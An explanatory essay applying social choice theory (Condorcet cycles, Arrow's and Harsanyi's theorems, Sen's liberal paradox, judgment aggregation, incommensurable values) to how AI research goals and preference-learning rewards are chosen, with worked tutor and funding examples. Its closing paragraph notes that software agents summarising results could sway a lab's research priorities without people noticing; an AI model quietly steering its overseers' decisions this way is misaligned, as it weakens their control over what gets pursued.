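Even with every option on the ballot, a vote may not produce a ranking. Suppose that 100 parents, 100 teachers and 100 pupils are choosing the main goal of a tutor:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | Examination marks | Independence | Enjoyment |
| Teachers | Independence | Enjoyment | Examination marks |
| Pupils | Enjoyment | Examination marks | Independence |

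Marks beat independence by 200 votes to 100, because parents and pupils prefer them. Independence beats enjoyment by the same margin, with the votes of parents and teachers. But enjoyment beats marks, again by 200 to 100. Whichever goal the school picks, there is another that two thirds of the voters prefer.

The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They give a lot of power to whoever arranges the votes. If the school first votes on marks against independence and then puts the winner against enjoyment, enjoyment wins. If it starts with independence against enjoyment and then puts the winner against marks, marks win. In this example the goal that enters last always wins, so a head teacher who knew everyone's rankings could get any result she liked by choosing the order of the votes, without casting one herself.

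The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty isn't peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that a procedure for combining rankings might reasonably have to meet. With three or more options, and more than one person to consult, no procedure meets them all. Every escape within Arrow's framework gives up at least one:

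| Condition | What it requires | A way to give it up, and the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The procedure works for any rankings people might have. | Use majority voting only where rankings follow a suitable pattern. There is no answer when they don't. |
| Social ordering | The result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle. | Allow ties that don't carry over from one pair to the next. Some group of people then each hold a veto. |
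| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers one goal to another, so does the group. | Fix the ranking by tradition. It can contradict what everybody wants. |
| Nondictatorship | No one person's strict preferences always prevail. | Let the head of the laboratory decide. Others matter only where she is indifferent. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of two goals depends only on how people rank those two. | Give points for each place in a ranking. A third goal can reverse the order of the first two. |

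The first escape is often available. Suppose the school is choosing how many hours a week pupils should spend with the tutor, and everyone likes a number less the further it is from their own favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting then produces no cycle, and the middle voter's favourite wins. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that the options in Condorcet's rankings can't be arranged on a line in this way. The rankings of the parents, teachers and pupils have the same pattern, so their three goals can't be either. The middle of three options on such a line can't be anyone's last choice, but each of the goals is last for some group.

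Under the second escape, the group's strict preferences must still be consistent. Allan Gibbard proved that if Arrow's other conditions also hold, some set of people will decide every matter on which they all agree, and any one of them can stop the group from strictly preferring the opposite of what that person wants. A research council run this way could fund what its most powerful members all liked, but would reach a stalemate whenever they differed.

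Arrow's theorem implies that no procedure can guarantee all five conditions before anyone knows how people will rank the options, but it doesn't imply that every vote goes wrong. If a committee's rankings show that one goal beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote, the committee has good reason to choose that goal, and the theorem is no argument against doing so.

### The vote inside preference learning

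Developers hold a vote of this kind when they fit a single reward to many people's choices between replies. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that the fitted reward ranks replies in the same order as a voting method called the Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the average chance that people prefer it to another reply. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs of replies drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can assign any number to any reply. Real training only approximates these conditions, so the resulting ranking will only approximately match the Borda count.

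Suppose that 100 people compare three replies to a pupil who is stuck. Reply x is a hint, y is a worked example of a similar problem, and z is the full answer. Sixty people rank them x, y, z, and forty rank them y, z, x. In a Borda count each person gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their third:

| Reply | Share who prefer it to x | Share who prefer it to y | Share who prefer it to z | Average | Borda points |
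|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, the hint | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 120 |
| y, the worked example | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 140 |
| z, the full answer | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 40 |

The worked example wins with 140 points to the hint's 120, although most people prefer the hint. If the developers drop the full answer, which nobody ranked first, the hint wins by 60 to 40, even though nobody's preferences have changed. This is the drawback of giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives. It makes the choice of candidate replies in Zhang and colleagues' study more important, because adding or removing a reply can decide which of the others a model learns to give.

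The reward also misrepresents people's preferences. Fitted to these comparisons, the standard formula gives the worked example a reward about 0.3 higher than the hint's, which implies that about 58% of people prefer the worked example, when in fact 40% do. No set of three rewards can match all three comparisons, so the formula produces the closest overall fit.

The Borda result may still be a sensible compromise, since forty people rank the hint last and nobody ranks the worked example last. But people can manipulate a Borda count by misreporting their preferences. If the sixty who like hints pretend to prefer the full answer to the worked example, the hint wins with 120 points, against 100 for the full answer and 80 for the worked example. Paid raters have little reason to do this for a homework reply. They would have more reason if the comparisons decided how a widely used model discusses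 abortion or immigration.

Counting preferences also ignores how much each choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college, trained on feedback from mostly well-off customers. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves the majority a little reading, but poorer students may miss information that would have let them afford college.

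Developers can at least find out where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted a range of possible rewards to each reply instead of a single number. They tested the method on a mix of comparisons, half in which people had picked the more helpful reply and half in which they had picked the less harmful one. An ordinary reward fitted to the same data scored a dangerous reply above a safe one on 25% of prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. One version of the new method, which judged each reply by the low end of its range, did so on 13%. It recognised helpful replies to harmless requests almost as well as the ordinary reward, at 66% against 68%. The method shows developers that they have to choose between the goals, but it doesn't settle which should take priority, and judging by the low end is itself a choice in favour of caution.

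### How much average benefit a method can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how badly a method can serve people on average. They assume that each person values each reply at a number between 0 and 1 and chooses between replies as in the model that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss, where a higher β means more reliable choices. At β = 5, someone whose values for two replies differ by 0.2 picks the one they value more 73% of the time.

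The distortion of a method is the best average value that any model could have given people, divided by the average value that the method delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. When each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible replies, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At β = 5 this is about 2.5, so even unlimited data can't guarantee more than about 39% of the best possible average.

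A version of the college chatbot example shows why. Suppose one reply explains the grant. Twenty of every hundred students value it at 1 and all other replies at 0. The remaining eighty value it at 0 and all other replies at 0.1. When the grant reply is compared with any other, the twenty almost always pick it. The eighty only slightly prefer the other reply, so they pick the grant reply about 38% of the time. Overall, students pick it in almost exactly half of the comparisons, and the other replies also split evenly against one another. Every reply therefore looks equally popular, although the grant reply is worth 0.20 on average and each of the others only 0.08. If there are fifty replies, a method that can't distinguish them will almost certainly miss the best one.

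A developer who has several comparisons from each person, and a record of who made them, could notice that the same students keep choosing the grant reply. Methods that treat every comparison as an anonymous vote discard this information. Researchers can look for such patterns in the dataset that Zhang and colleagues released, because many of its annotators took part in several conversations and 44% of their choices come with an explanation.

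The methods also differ in how good an average result they guarantee. For the Borda count at β = 5, Gölz and colleagues prove only that people get at least 16% of the best possible average. Nash learning, a newer method, guarantees 39%, the most any method can. It finds a mixture of replies that no other mixture would beat in a vote. It would always choose the hint over the worked example and the full answer, because the hint beats both. For the parents, teachers and pupils, it would serve each goal a third of the time.

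The gap widens in ordinary training, where developers keep the tuned model close to the original one. Suppose most comparisons set replies a and b against a very popular reply c, which the original model almost never gives. The fitted reward then mainly reflects how a and b do against c. But the tuned model can hardly ever give c, so training mostly affects how often it gives a or b, the pair that the reward describes worst. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of standard methods can grow exponentially with β in such cases, while the guarantee for Nash learning stays the same.

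These results are all worst cases, and nobody has measured how much average benefit widely used models lose in this way. The results apply to benchmarks as well as training. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people compare replies from two unnamed models, fits the same kind of formula to everyone's votes. A model could rank first because it is slightly better for most people's casual questions, even if a lower-ranked model is far more useful on average. A researcher who aims for the top of this leaderboard to avoid stating a purpose has still accepted a particular way of weighing people's purposes against one another.

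### Adding benefits across people

Averaging people's benefits makes sense only if one person's benefit can be compared with another's. Arrow thought it couldn't, which is why his theorem uses only rankings. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi instead asked people to consider gambles as well as certain outcomes.

Suppose parents most like the tutor that raises marks and least like the one that makes mathematics enjoyable. They find a mixed tutor, which does some of both, exactly as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of the marks tutor and a 30% chance of the enjoyment tutor. If the best option counts as 1 and the worst as 0, the mixed tutor is worth 0.7 to them. Pupils most like the enjoyment tutor and least like the marks tutor, and a similar comparison gives the mixed tutor a value of 0.6 for them.

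Harsanyi's theorem has three conditions. Each person's preferences among gambles are consistent enough for numbers of this kind to represent them. The group's preferences are consistent in the same way. And whenever everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the group is too. It follows that the group must rank outcomes by a weighted sum:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Here u₁ to uₙ are the values of an outcome to each person, and a₁ to aₙ are the weights. If the group must also prefer any gamble that is better for somebody and worse for nobody, all the weights are positive.

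The theorem does not supply the weights. A parent's choices between gambles show how she compares outcomes for herself, but not whether the gap between her best and worst outcomes is larger than a pupil's. Setting both gaps at 1 is only a convention. Arrow's objection therefore still applies, because somebody has to judge how much the choice matters to each side.

That judgment may not need to be very exact. Treat the parents as one person with a weight of 1, and the pupils as one person with a weight of w:

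| Tutor | Value to parents | Value to pupils | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Enjoyment | 0 | 1 | w |
| Mixed | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 + 0.6w |

The mixed tutor has the highest sum whenever w is between 0.5 and 1.75, so two governors could disagree about whether the parents or the pupils had more at stake and both support it. People often make rough comparisons like this, as when a nurse decides whose pain to treat first. A rough comparison is enough to see that the grant matters more to a student who can't otherwise afford college than a shorter reply does to one who can.

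A more serious objection is that Harsanyi's sum doesn't account for fair chances. If a school has one place with a human tutor and two pupils who would benefit equally, many people would rather toss a coin than give the place to one of them outright. With equal weights, the sum is the same either way. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a group can reasonably prefer the coin toss, in which case its preferences don't satisfy the theorem's second condition. Anyone who ranks research goals by total benefit has to add a concern for fair chances separately or argue that fair chances don't matter.

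### Self-chosen projects and other people's opinions

The weighted sum and the majority vote both count whatever people want, including what they want for one another. This is a problem for Gupta's ideal of self-chosen life projects. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) proved that a procedure which accepts any preferences can't always both follow unanimous preferences and give each person the final say on even one private matter.

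Sen's own example, the subject of Econlib's *Lady Chatterley's Lover or the Poverty of Social Choice*, is about who should read a scandalous novel. The same problem can arise with projects. Suppose two brothers share an AI coach that can teach at most one of them to play poker for money. Sam disapproves of gambling. He would prefer that nobody learn, but would rather learn himself than have his reckless brother do it. Leo would enjoy learning the game, but would get even more enjoyment from seeing his solemn brother learn it.

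| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | Nobody learns | Sam learns | Leo learns |
| Leo | Sam learns | Leo learns | Nobody learns |

If the choice is between "Sam learns" and "nobody learns", Sam's preference should decide because it is his life, so "nobody learns" should rank higher. For the same reason, "Leo learns" should rank above "nobody learns". But both brothers prefer "Sam learns" to "Leo learns", so the three judgments form a cycle, like the votes of the parents, teachers and pupils.

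The cycle disappears if each brother stops caring what the other does, so a procedure could avoid it by ignoring preferences about other people's private lives. It would then need a rule for which parts of a life are private, and Leo's gambling may well affect Sam. The brothers could also make a deal. If each exercises his right, Sam refuses and Leo learns, but both would prefer that Sam learn instead. They could agree to that, provided somebody checks that Sam practises. But Sam would then spend his evenings on a game he despises to keep his brother away from it, which doesn't fit what Gupta means by a meaningful project.

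Gupta's most natural answer is to let each brother decide for himself and accept the result, even though both would prefer that Sam learn poker. Someone who wanted only to satisfy preferences would have Sam learn poker. The two views therefore lead to different advice even when nobody is misinformed or manipulated.

Describing freedom differently doesn't seem to avoid the problem. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that a version of it also arises under the republican account, in which people are free if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. Mapping Ignorance reports a result by the philosopher Hun Chung that extends the conflict to people who understand the same events differently.

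Researchers who ask the public about AI could reduce the difficulty by asking what people want for themselves separately from what they want for everyone. A few people in PRISM rejected human-like AI because they feared it would replace human relationships. Their objection could be about their own friendships or about the kind of society they want to live in, and a developer should respond differently to each. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that people can't say which they mean by choosing between two replies.

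### Three reviewers and one Purpose Statement

Committees can run into trouble even when nobody has a preference to satisfy and the members only want to judge correctly. Suppose that a conference will endorse a Purpose Statement if, and only if, the project would help the people it names, the proposed mechanism is plausible, and the failure mode is testable. Three reviewers accept this rule and read the same statement:

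| | Helps the people named? | Plausible mechanism? | Testable failure mode? | Endorse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise while all three reject the conclusion. The authors could therefore receive a decision that contradicts the reasons given for it. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a case with the same pattern, in which three employees vote on giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment.

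The conference could decide by the votes on the premises, but it would then endorse a statement that no reviewer would endorse. It could decide by the votes on the conclusion, but it would then reject the statement without a reason that most reviewers share. It could also keep the rejection and overrule the majority on one of the premises, but it would have to say which. List and Pettit prove that no procedure, including majority voting, can accept every consistent combination of views, treat all members equally, apply the same rule to every question and always produce complete and consistent group judgments.

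A later paper, *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002), identifies a pattern of views that avoids the contradiction. It requires that the reviewers can be lined up so that, on every question, all those who say yes stand on one side of all those who say no. For example, reviewers who differed only in strictness could be lined up from most to least strict, and the group's majority judgments would match those of the reviewer in the middle. The three reviewers above can't be lined up this way, because each is alone in rejecting one premise, so whoever stood in the middle would reject a premise that the reviewers on both sides accept.

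Which kind of vote to use depends on what the authors and the public need from the decision. If a conference wants authors to be able to fix a rejected statement, it should probably vote on the premises, because those votes identify a fault. If endorsement gives a project money or access to pupils, unanimous rejection seems reason enough to refuse it, and the conference can publish the three reviewers' separate objections.

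Gupta's proposal to revise purposes over time makes consistency harder. List and Pettit give the example of a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and then has to decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. A laboratory could similarly vote to serve the weakest pupils first, later vote to keep the price of its tutor low, and then find that reaching them requires expensive human support. If the laboratory votes on each question separately, it may make commitments it can't all keep. It needs a procedure for reopening an earlier decision when a later one conflicts with it.

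### When a field needs one ranking

A research field can often avoid choosing a single goal. One laboratory can build a tutor for examination marks, another for independence and a third for enjoyment, and schools can use whichever suits them. Parents, teachers and pupils then do not need a joint ranking of the three goals, and Arrow's theorem does not limit how many goals researchers can pursue.

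Some choices about a single system can also be left to its users. People in PRISM often distinguished what an AI should do by default from what it should do if asked. An AI tutor could begin with a hint and give the full answer to anyone who requests it twice. This doesn't work for choices that affect other people, since a guardrail against building weapons is useless if each user can switch it off.

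The theorems matter most where people have to share one result. A company that trains one default model on everyone's feedback has to combine their preferences, as does a leaderboard with a single first place or a conference that sets one standard for endorsing Purpose Statements. Those in charge should say which method they use and which condition it violates, because the method can determine the outcome.

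Funders are somewhere in between. They can support several goals at once, but they have to divide a limited budget, and majority votes on a division can also go in circles. Suppose that each group cares only about its own favourite goal, and the shares of 100 units are as follows:

| Proposal | Parents' goal | Teachers' goal | Pupils' goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
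| C | 0 | 10 | 90 |

Parents and pupils prefer goal B to A, teachers and pupils prefer C to B, and parents and teachers prefer A to C. This disagreement is easier to accommodate than one where everyone must share a single goal, because the funder can divide the money. Equal shares are an obvious compromise, and even under an unequal split, the group with the smallest share still has some research that serves it. Equal shares fail only when a third of the money is too little to build anything useful, and then the funder has to choose.

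A field that keeps several purposes can therefore avoid much of the problem that Arrow's theorem describes, provided that its laboratories and funders differ in theirs. If they all tune their systems to similar feedback and compete on the same leaderboard, they have in effect adopted one ranking. Zhang and colleagues found that the 21 models they tested were similar, which suggests that developers have already moved some way toward a single ranking without voting on whether they should.

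## Choosing research when values share no common scale

Each parent, teacher and pupil who voted on the tutor's main goal could rank the three goals, but the group could not. A single person can also be unable to rank options. Suppose that a research council can afford either a mathematics tutor that would reach 4,000 pupils or a speech recogniser that would help a small community keep its language in use. A member of the council has studied both proposals and thinks that neither is better. Even if the member is right, the proposals may not be equally good.

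### The small-improvement argument

If the projects were exactly equal, any improvement to the tutor would make it better than the speech recogniser. Suppose its designers could reach 50 more pupils at no extra cost. The council member agrees that the new tutor is better than the old one, but she still doesn't think it is better than the recogniser. The old tutor and the recogniser therefore can't have been equally good.

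The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Joseph Raz's well-known example is a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and the philosopher Ruth Chang named the reasoning behind it the small-improvement argument. Options that are incommensurable overall can still be easy to compare in one respect, so the council can say at once which project costs less per user.

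The council can justify funding one of the projects without ranking them because, as Sen points out, a choice can be justified if the chosen option is no worse than any other. This answers the objection that people compare options like these whenever they choose between them. The council's choice need not mean that it thinks the funded project is better.

The objection is stronger when it concerns a long series of choices. Suppose the council always prefers the recogniser if the tutor would reach fewer than 2,000 pupils, and always prefers the tutor if it would reach more than 6,000. The council is clearly weighing pupils against speakers of the language. But between 2,000 and 6,000 it sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other, and 50 more pupils make no difference, so its choices reveal a range rather than a single exchange rate. A funder can rely on the comparisons outside that range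 even if no single number inside it is correct.

Philosophers disagree about what happens inside the range. Some think that one project is better and the council doesn't know which. Others, including John Broome, think the comparison is vague, since "better" may have borderline cases just as "bald" does. Chang thinks the projects are "on a par", a fourth relation in addition to better, worse and equal. Her argument can be applied to a series of language projects that starts with the original recogniser, with each project slightly poorer than the one before, and ends with one that records only ten words. The tutor is clearly better than that last project. Chang holds that if two very different things are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect can't make them incomparable. So the tutor must be comparable with every project in the series, including the original recogniser.

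The explanations lead to different advice. Another study might settle the matter if the council just doesn't know which project is better. But if the projects are on a par, more study won't help, and the council should pick one.

Once the council has chosen, it should usually stick with its choice. Suppose it starts the tutor, drops it a year later for a recogniser, and then drops that for a slightly worse tutor. Each switch seems permissible, because the new project is not worse than the one it replaces, but the council ends up with a worse tutor than it had at the start. Broome answers that people may change their minds if they disown the earlier decision. Chang argues that committing to one of two options on a par creates a new reason to carry on with it. A written purpose could record such a commitment, so that the council doesn't reopen the question each time somebody proposes an attractive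 alternative.

### Discarding dominated projects

A council can often narrow its choice without a common scale. One project dominates another if it is at least as good by every criterion and better by at least one, and the council can safely drop any project that another dominates. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) recommends benchmarks that work this way. Every model that no other model dominates would share the top of the leaderboard. People could still combine the scores into one if they said how and published the separate scores too.

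Suppose the council scores three projects from 0 to 10 on two criteria:

| Project | Help for pupils | Help for the language |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics tutor | 10 | 0 |
| Speech recogniser | 0 | 10 |
| Bilingual tutor | 4 | 4 |

None of these dominates another. The bilingual tutor does more for pupils than the recogniser and more for the language than the mathematics tutor. But a council that ranks projects by a weighted sum will never choose it. If pupils have weight w and the language has weight 1 − w, the sums are:

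- Mathematics tutor: 10w
- Speech recogniser: 10(1 − w)
- Bilingual tutor: 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4

The mathematics tutor scores at least 5 when w is 0.5 or more, and the recogniser scores more than 5 when w is less than 0.5. The bilingual tutor loses whatever the weights, which the council could fail to notice while arguing about them.

Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the council can combine the other two projects. If half the money buys half the benefit, splitting it gives 5 for pupils and 5 for the language, which is better for both than the bilingual tutor. If each project needs the whole budget to work, a split achieves nothing, and the bilingual tutor is the only way to help both groups this year. If both groups can wait, the council could fund the tutor one year and the recogniser the next, which gives 10 and 10 over two years, compared with 8 and 8 from two years of bilingual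 tutoring.

Some formulas do select the bilingual tutor. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of them for combining several people's benefits, with a number α that sets how heavily inequality counts against an option. With the two scores x and y in place of people's benefits, and α not equal to 1, the formula is:

W = [(x^(1−α) + y^(1−α)) / 2]^(1/(1−α))

At α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary average, so the specialised projects get 5 and the bilingual tutor gets 4. At α = 0.5 the specialised projects fall to 2.5 and the tutor still gets 4. The tutor scores higher whenever α is above about 0.24. But the formula treats a point for pupils as comparable with a point for the language, which the council member doubted. Sorensen and colleagues concede that benchmarks for trading objectives off, like most of machine learning, are incompatible with the view that some values can't be traded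 off.

Discarding dominated projects avoids that assumption, so people with different values can do it together, and it can guide a whole field. But it leaves too many options. If 100 projects have unrelated scores on two criteria, about 5 remain on average. With three criteria about 14 remain, and with six about 59. Real scores are often related, because a competent team tends to do well on several criteria, and this lowers the numbers. Still, a long list of purposes will leave many serious proposals, and anyone who wants to keep a weak one from being discarded can add a criterion on which it does well.

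### Dividing the budget

The council can then divide its money among purposes and compare each project only with others that serve the same purpose. It would compare tutors with other tutors and would not have to weigh pupils against languages, though it would still have to decide how much money each purpose gets.

Giving each purpose an equal share is less neutral than it looks, because the result depends on how the purposes are listed. If they are education, health and languages, health gets a third, but splitting health into physical and mental health raises its total to half. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe the same problem in systems that give several viewpoints equal weight, where dividing one viewpoint into two can increase its influence even though nobody's opinion has changed.

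Shares could instead be proportional to the number of people who support each purpose. Then a language whose only supporters were its 3,000 speakers, in a country of 60 million, would get £5,000 from a budget of £100 million. A guaranteed minimum for each purpose would protect small groups, but would also give people a reason to invent purposes. Fixed shares of any kind waste money in a year when one purpose attracts no good proposals. The council could reduce the waste by letting unspent money carry over, which would also help a purpose whose yearly share is too small to build anything.

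The council could set the shares itself, take them from a legislature or ask a panel of citizens to set them. For machine learning as a whole, the shares result from separate decisions by companies, governments and universities. Each funder controls only part of the result, but a public funder can still help guide the field by considering what others spend when it divides its own budget. Suppose companies spend 90 units on products for well-off adults and the council has 10 units. If the council divides these equally among well-off adults, pupils and small languages, each gets about 3.3 units from it. If it leaves the adults to the companies, pupils and small languages get 5 each.

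### Agreeing on a project without agreeing on why

Sometimes nobody needs to decide which value matters more, because everyone wants the same project. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls called a version of this an overlapping consensus. People with different religions and philosophies accept the same basic principles of a just society, each for their own moral reasons. Their agreement can therefore outlast a change in who holds power, unlike a truce that each side keeps only while it is too weak to win.

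The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described more modest agreements in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). Judges often agree on how to decide a case without sharing a general theory of law. Similarly, some people may support protecting an endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, and others because they hope it will yield a medicine.

People could support the speech recogniser for different reasons. Elders may want their grandchildren to hear the old stories, a clinic may want to understand its older patients, and linguists may want to study the grammar. All could sign a Purpose Statement that names the speakers as beneficiaries and sets a maximum error rate, without saying what the language is ultimately for.

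The groups may disagree when the project changes. If a company offers to buy the recordings, the linguists may want to publish them instead, the elders may regard some stories as private, and the clinic has to protect its patients. The signed statement doesn't help them decide, because the groups left their reasons out. They could reduce this risk by recording each group's reasons next to the statement, without asking the others to endorse them.

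Such agreements also favour projects nobody objects to over projects one group badly needs. They work well for resources that much of a field shares, such as public datasets and safety tests. They can't supply a complete research agenda, because some important choices concern projects that one group wants and another thinks are wrong.

### Systems that are themselves plural

A developer can also build one system that serves people with different values. Gupta includes pluralistic system behaviour among his research directions, and Sorensen and colleagues define three forms that it could take. Suppose somebody asks a language model whether their town should ban cars from its high street:

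- An Overton-pluralistic model sets out all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- A steerable model answers from the perspective that the user specifies, such as a shopkeeper's or a wheelchair user's.
- A distributional model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do. If half of the town's residents want a ban, about half of the model's replies support one.

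Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that models do poorly at the Overton form unless asked for it. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,208 Americans on 60 questions, grouped them by viewpoint, and measured the share of viewpoints whose holders felt a model's answer represented them. Eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 would mean every group felt represented, though newer models may do better. On carbon emissions, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini represented only the majority who favoured regulation, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick represented a minority who wanted to balance regulation against the economy.

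People who disagree about an issue can still agree on what a good reply looks like, and a simple instruction seems to help a model write one. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from 7,434 Americans on 20 divisive issues, including abortion and gun control. They instructed GPT-5.4 to write balanced answers, each with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. The two sides approved of these answers almost equally, with an average gap below 5%. Approval was on average less than 10% lower than for answers that took the reader's side.

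The study covers only two sides of each issue. A reply with six viewpoints would be longer and might annoy more people. Developers also have to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. A town council that has read all of them must still decide whether to close the street.

*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that models tuned in the usual way to follow instructions are hard to steer, meaning that they struggle to adapt to the perspective a prompt gives them. The paper's own tuning method mostly restored this ability. In 15 comparisons of multiple-choice accuracy, models tuned with that method matched the original untuned models in 10, beat them in 3 and did worse in 2. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from how developers usually tune models, and to be avoidable.

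A model that changes its answer when told to speak for a group may still misrepresent that group. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring the distance between the model's answers and the group's real ones, both before and after the instruction. If the distance from wheelchair users' answers starts at 0.30, where 0 is a perfect match, a fall to 0.10 means the instruction worked, while a rise to 0.45 means the model may have replaced its usual answers with a stereotype. Even correct answers can be misleading. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports that in one of the fields it studied, models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how closely they followed an organisation's way of deciding.

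Ordinary tuning harms the distributional form most. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers with those of survey respondents and found that the distance between Google's Gemma model and respondents in Japan rose from 0.33 before tuning to 0.51 afterwards. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that a tuned model playing the same person gave the same answer every time on more than half of the questions. Asking the same model to describe how opinion was divided produced less than half the error of combining simulated respondents. Asking for percentages is therefore a better way to estimate the spread of opinion than asking for imitations. *SimBench* (2025) found that tuned models imitate people better on questions where people agree, which is where pluralism matters least.

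A match with the whole population can also hide errors about the groups within it. In a hypothetical case from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still matches the overall 50% but is badly wrong about both groups. Many uses, such as helping a pupil with algebra, also don't call for replies drawn at random from the public's opinions.

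All three forms describe how a system behaves once somebody has decided to build it. A company could make its chatbot perfectly balanced and still spend its whole research budget on advertising. A field could do something close to the distributional form by dividing money in proportion to people's priorities, but this would leave small groups with very little.

### Values that people judge wiser

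A chatbot that could present every viewpoint would still need to know what matters in a particular conversation. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to learn this from 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three requests to a chatbot, which came from the Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, and somebody asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. GPT-4 interviewed each participant and listed their criteria for a good reply on a "values card".

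GPT-4 also wrote stories in which a character moves from one value to another. Each participant read three and said whether the character had become wiser. When most agreed that the character had, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one and labelled it with the kind of situation. The resulting graph, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. Some of the arrows are relevant to Overton pluralism, because participants thought it wiser to help users articulate their own understanding than to give them a list of diverse viewpoints.

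Klingefjord and colleagues count a new value as wiser than an old one in a situation if someone who has learned to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one there. The new value may clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it with something else. "Wiser" doesn't refer to an amount of anything, so people can make this judgment without a scale that covers both values.

To find the leading values, the researchers used PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links between them. If people judge A wiser than B and D wiser than A, the judgment that A is wiser than B also raises D's score. Each value's score summarises people's judgments and does not measure how good the value is.

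Participants liked the process, which took a median of 15 minutes. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place. The graph may also reflect expertise. In the 60 conversations where participants said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". This value rose in the PageRank order as the researchers added more people's judgments, but it slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. That is encouraging, though it concerns one value and one topic.

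The stories are the weakest part of the method. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been approving a persuasive story. They acknowledge this risk, and could test for it by telling some participants each story in reverse. There is also little data. With three stories per participant, the study collected at most 1,500 judgments, an average of no more than 15 for each of the 100 arrows. Nobody had trained a model on the graph when the paper appeared, so the paper has no evidence on whether such a model would make users better off.

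The moral graph suits a single system that handles the same kinds of situation repeatedly. A research council could borrow the method and ask people which values are wiser when, say, a project would help a few people a great deal. The answers might improve its discussions, but the council would still need to judge what each project costs and whether it is likely to work. Klingefjord and colleagues also say their process can't resolve cases where one side can gain only if the other loses. For these they suggest a vote or separate models for different people. Separate models are a reasonable solution for a chatbot, but a council that has spent its whole budget on the tutor can't also pay for the speech recogniser.

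## Who may set and contest the purposes

A research council that funds the tutor instead of the speech recogniser makes that choice on behalf of pupils, speakers of the language and taxpayers. Gupta's purpose governance would give these people a say, but most people who set priorities in machine learning currently answer to an employer or other researchers.

### Who decides now

Companies decide which systems to build and which experiments get computing power. Funders choose proposals, and conference committees choose papers. Benchmark authors choose tasks that thousands of people may then work on. Few institutions have this influence. Bernard Koch, Emily Denton and colleagues found in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021) that datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the dataset uses they counted.

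OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that the company's research staff now use 3.1 workdays of effort from software agents for every workday of their own. It adds that "people still set our research priorities". Here "people" means OpenAI's own staff and managers, as opposed to software. OpenAI doesn't say which of them decide, or how they settle disagreements.

The company's data support the claim only weakly. Very little of the text the agents produce is high-level planning, but a decision to drop a project takes very few words. An agent that summarises results for a manager may also influence priorities without planning anything.

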